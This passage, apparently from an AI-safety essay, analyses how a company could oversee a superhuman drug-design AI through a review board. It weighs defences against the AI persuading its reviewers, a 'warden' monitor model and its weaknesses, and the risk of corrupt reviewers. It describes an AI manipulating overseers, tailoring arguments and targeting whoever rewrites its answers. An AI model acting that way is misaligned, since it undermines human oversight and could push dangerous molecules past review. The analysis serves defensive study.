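The company could train its system on laboratory results instead of the board's verdicts, which would remove the direct reward for pleasing the board. But this is slow and works only for qualities that a laboratory can measure.

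### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to allow no dialogue. The system gives one answer and never learns how the reviewers responded, so it can't adjust its case to their objections. But the reviewers can't question it either, and in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people often caught the AI's mistakes by getting it to contradict itself. The company could let reviewers question a critic in another compartment instead, but it would have to trust the critic a little more.

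A second person or a simple program could rewrite each answer in plain, standard language before the reviewers see it. This removes flattery, urgency and clever phrasing. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion was more closely linked to the number of claims than to the number of words, so a rewrite that keeps every claim may keep much of the persuasive effect. Deleting every claim that the reviewers cannot check would be better. A person who does the rewriting must still read the original answers, so the AI would gain the most by persuading that person.

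Anonymity stops a system from tailoring its answers to a particular reviewer. Wachowiak and colleagues gave some hostile advisers a personality profile of the person they were advising, and it made no significant difference. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate effect, but anonymity may matter less for this purpose than one would expect. Reviewers should be anonymous to the system and to outsiders, but the board has to know who they are, or a false reviewer like the one in AISI's case could join them.

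Rotating reviewers brings in people who haven't spent three years reading the system's answers. This helps less if the whole profession has learned from those answers, because a new toxicologist will already share the old one's belief that a certain chemical group is safe.

Requiring several people to agree can help a great deal, depending on the voting rule. The table applies the success rates of the hostile advisers in the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues to a board of three whose members are persuaded independently.

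| | One reviewer | Majority of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without warnings | 65.4% | 72% | 28% |
| With warnings from a second AI | 30.4% | 22% | 2.8% |

When most people fall for an argument, a majority vote is worse than a single reviewer. Requiring unanimity is safer in both rows, but the figures in the last column are too optimistic if all three reviewers read the same persuasive answer or discuss it before they vote.

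The program that gave the warnings, which Wachowiak and colleagues call a warden, read each conversation and sent the person private advice. It couldn't block anything, and it was a weaker model than the hostile adviser. It helped least in the hiring decision, where the improvement could have been due to chance. It also raised false alarms, and honest advisers succeeded 8.6 percentage points less often when it was present.

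A warden looks for signs of manipulation in a conversation, so it would be of little use when the AI's only output is a molecule's formula. People also tended to trust the warden, rating it 3.9 out of 5 on average for trustworthiness, so a hostile warden would be well placed to mislead them.

### What the reviewers want

All these defences assume that the reviewers won't abuse their position, but some may. Even if no AI system does anything wrong, the people who control a superhuman drug-design AI can ask it for poisons, sell its best molecules to a rival, or approve a dangerous drug because someone has paid or threatened them.

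Even refusals create an opportunity for harm. When the board rejects a molecule for being lethal, the formula stays on file. After some years the company has a catalogue of unusual poisons, and the reviewers know where it is and what each poison does.

Adding reviewers makes corrupt approval harder but theft easier. Suppose each of three reviewers has an independent 2% chance of being corrupt, and all three must approve a molecule. The chance that all three are corrupt is 0.0008%, but the chance that at least one is corrupt and could steal a formula is about 5.9%. Independence is again a generous assumption, since a criminal group or government that can threaten one reviewer's family can probably threaten three.

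The company can limit what each person can take. It could require two people to open any file, keep the reviewers' names from outsiders, and have someone outside the project check who asked for what. Reviewers should also have a safe way to report a threat or a bribe without losing their jobs. These measures are common in banks and weapons laboratories, where they sometimes fail.

They don't constrain the people at the top, who choose the reviewers and can replace them. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related concern about persuasive AI, that even if everyone could use the best systems, the companies that build them would decide which positions the systems will argue for. The directors of the drug company would also decide which diseases its system works on, and whether anyone outside learns what else it has found. Only an outside authority with access to the records could check the directors.

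That authority would need the refused answers as well as the approved ones. Deleting the refused formulas would remove the catalogue of poisons, but it would also destroy much of the evidence that the system's proposals had changed over the years, or that someone had been asking for the wrong things.
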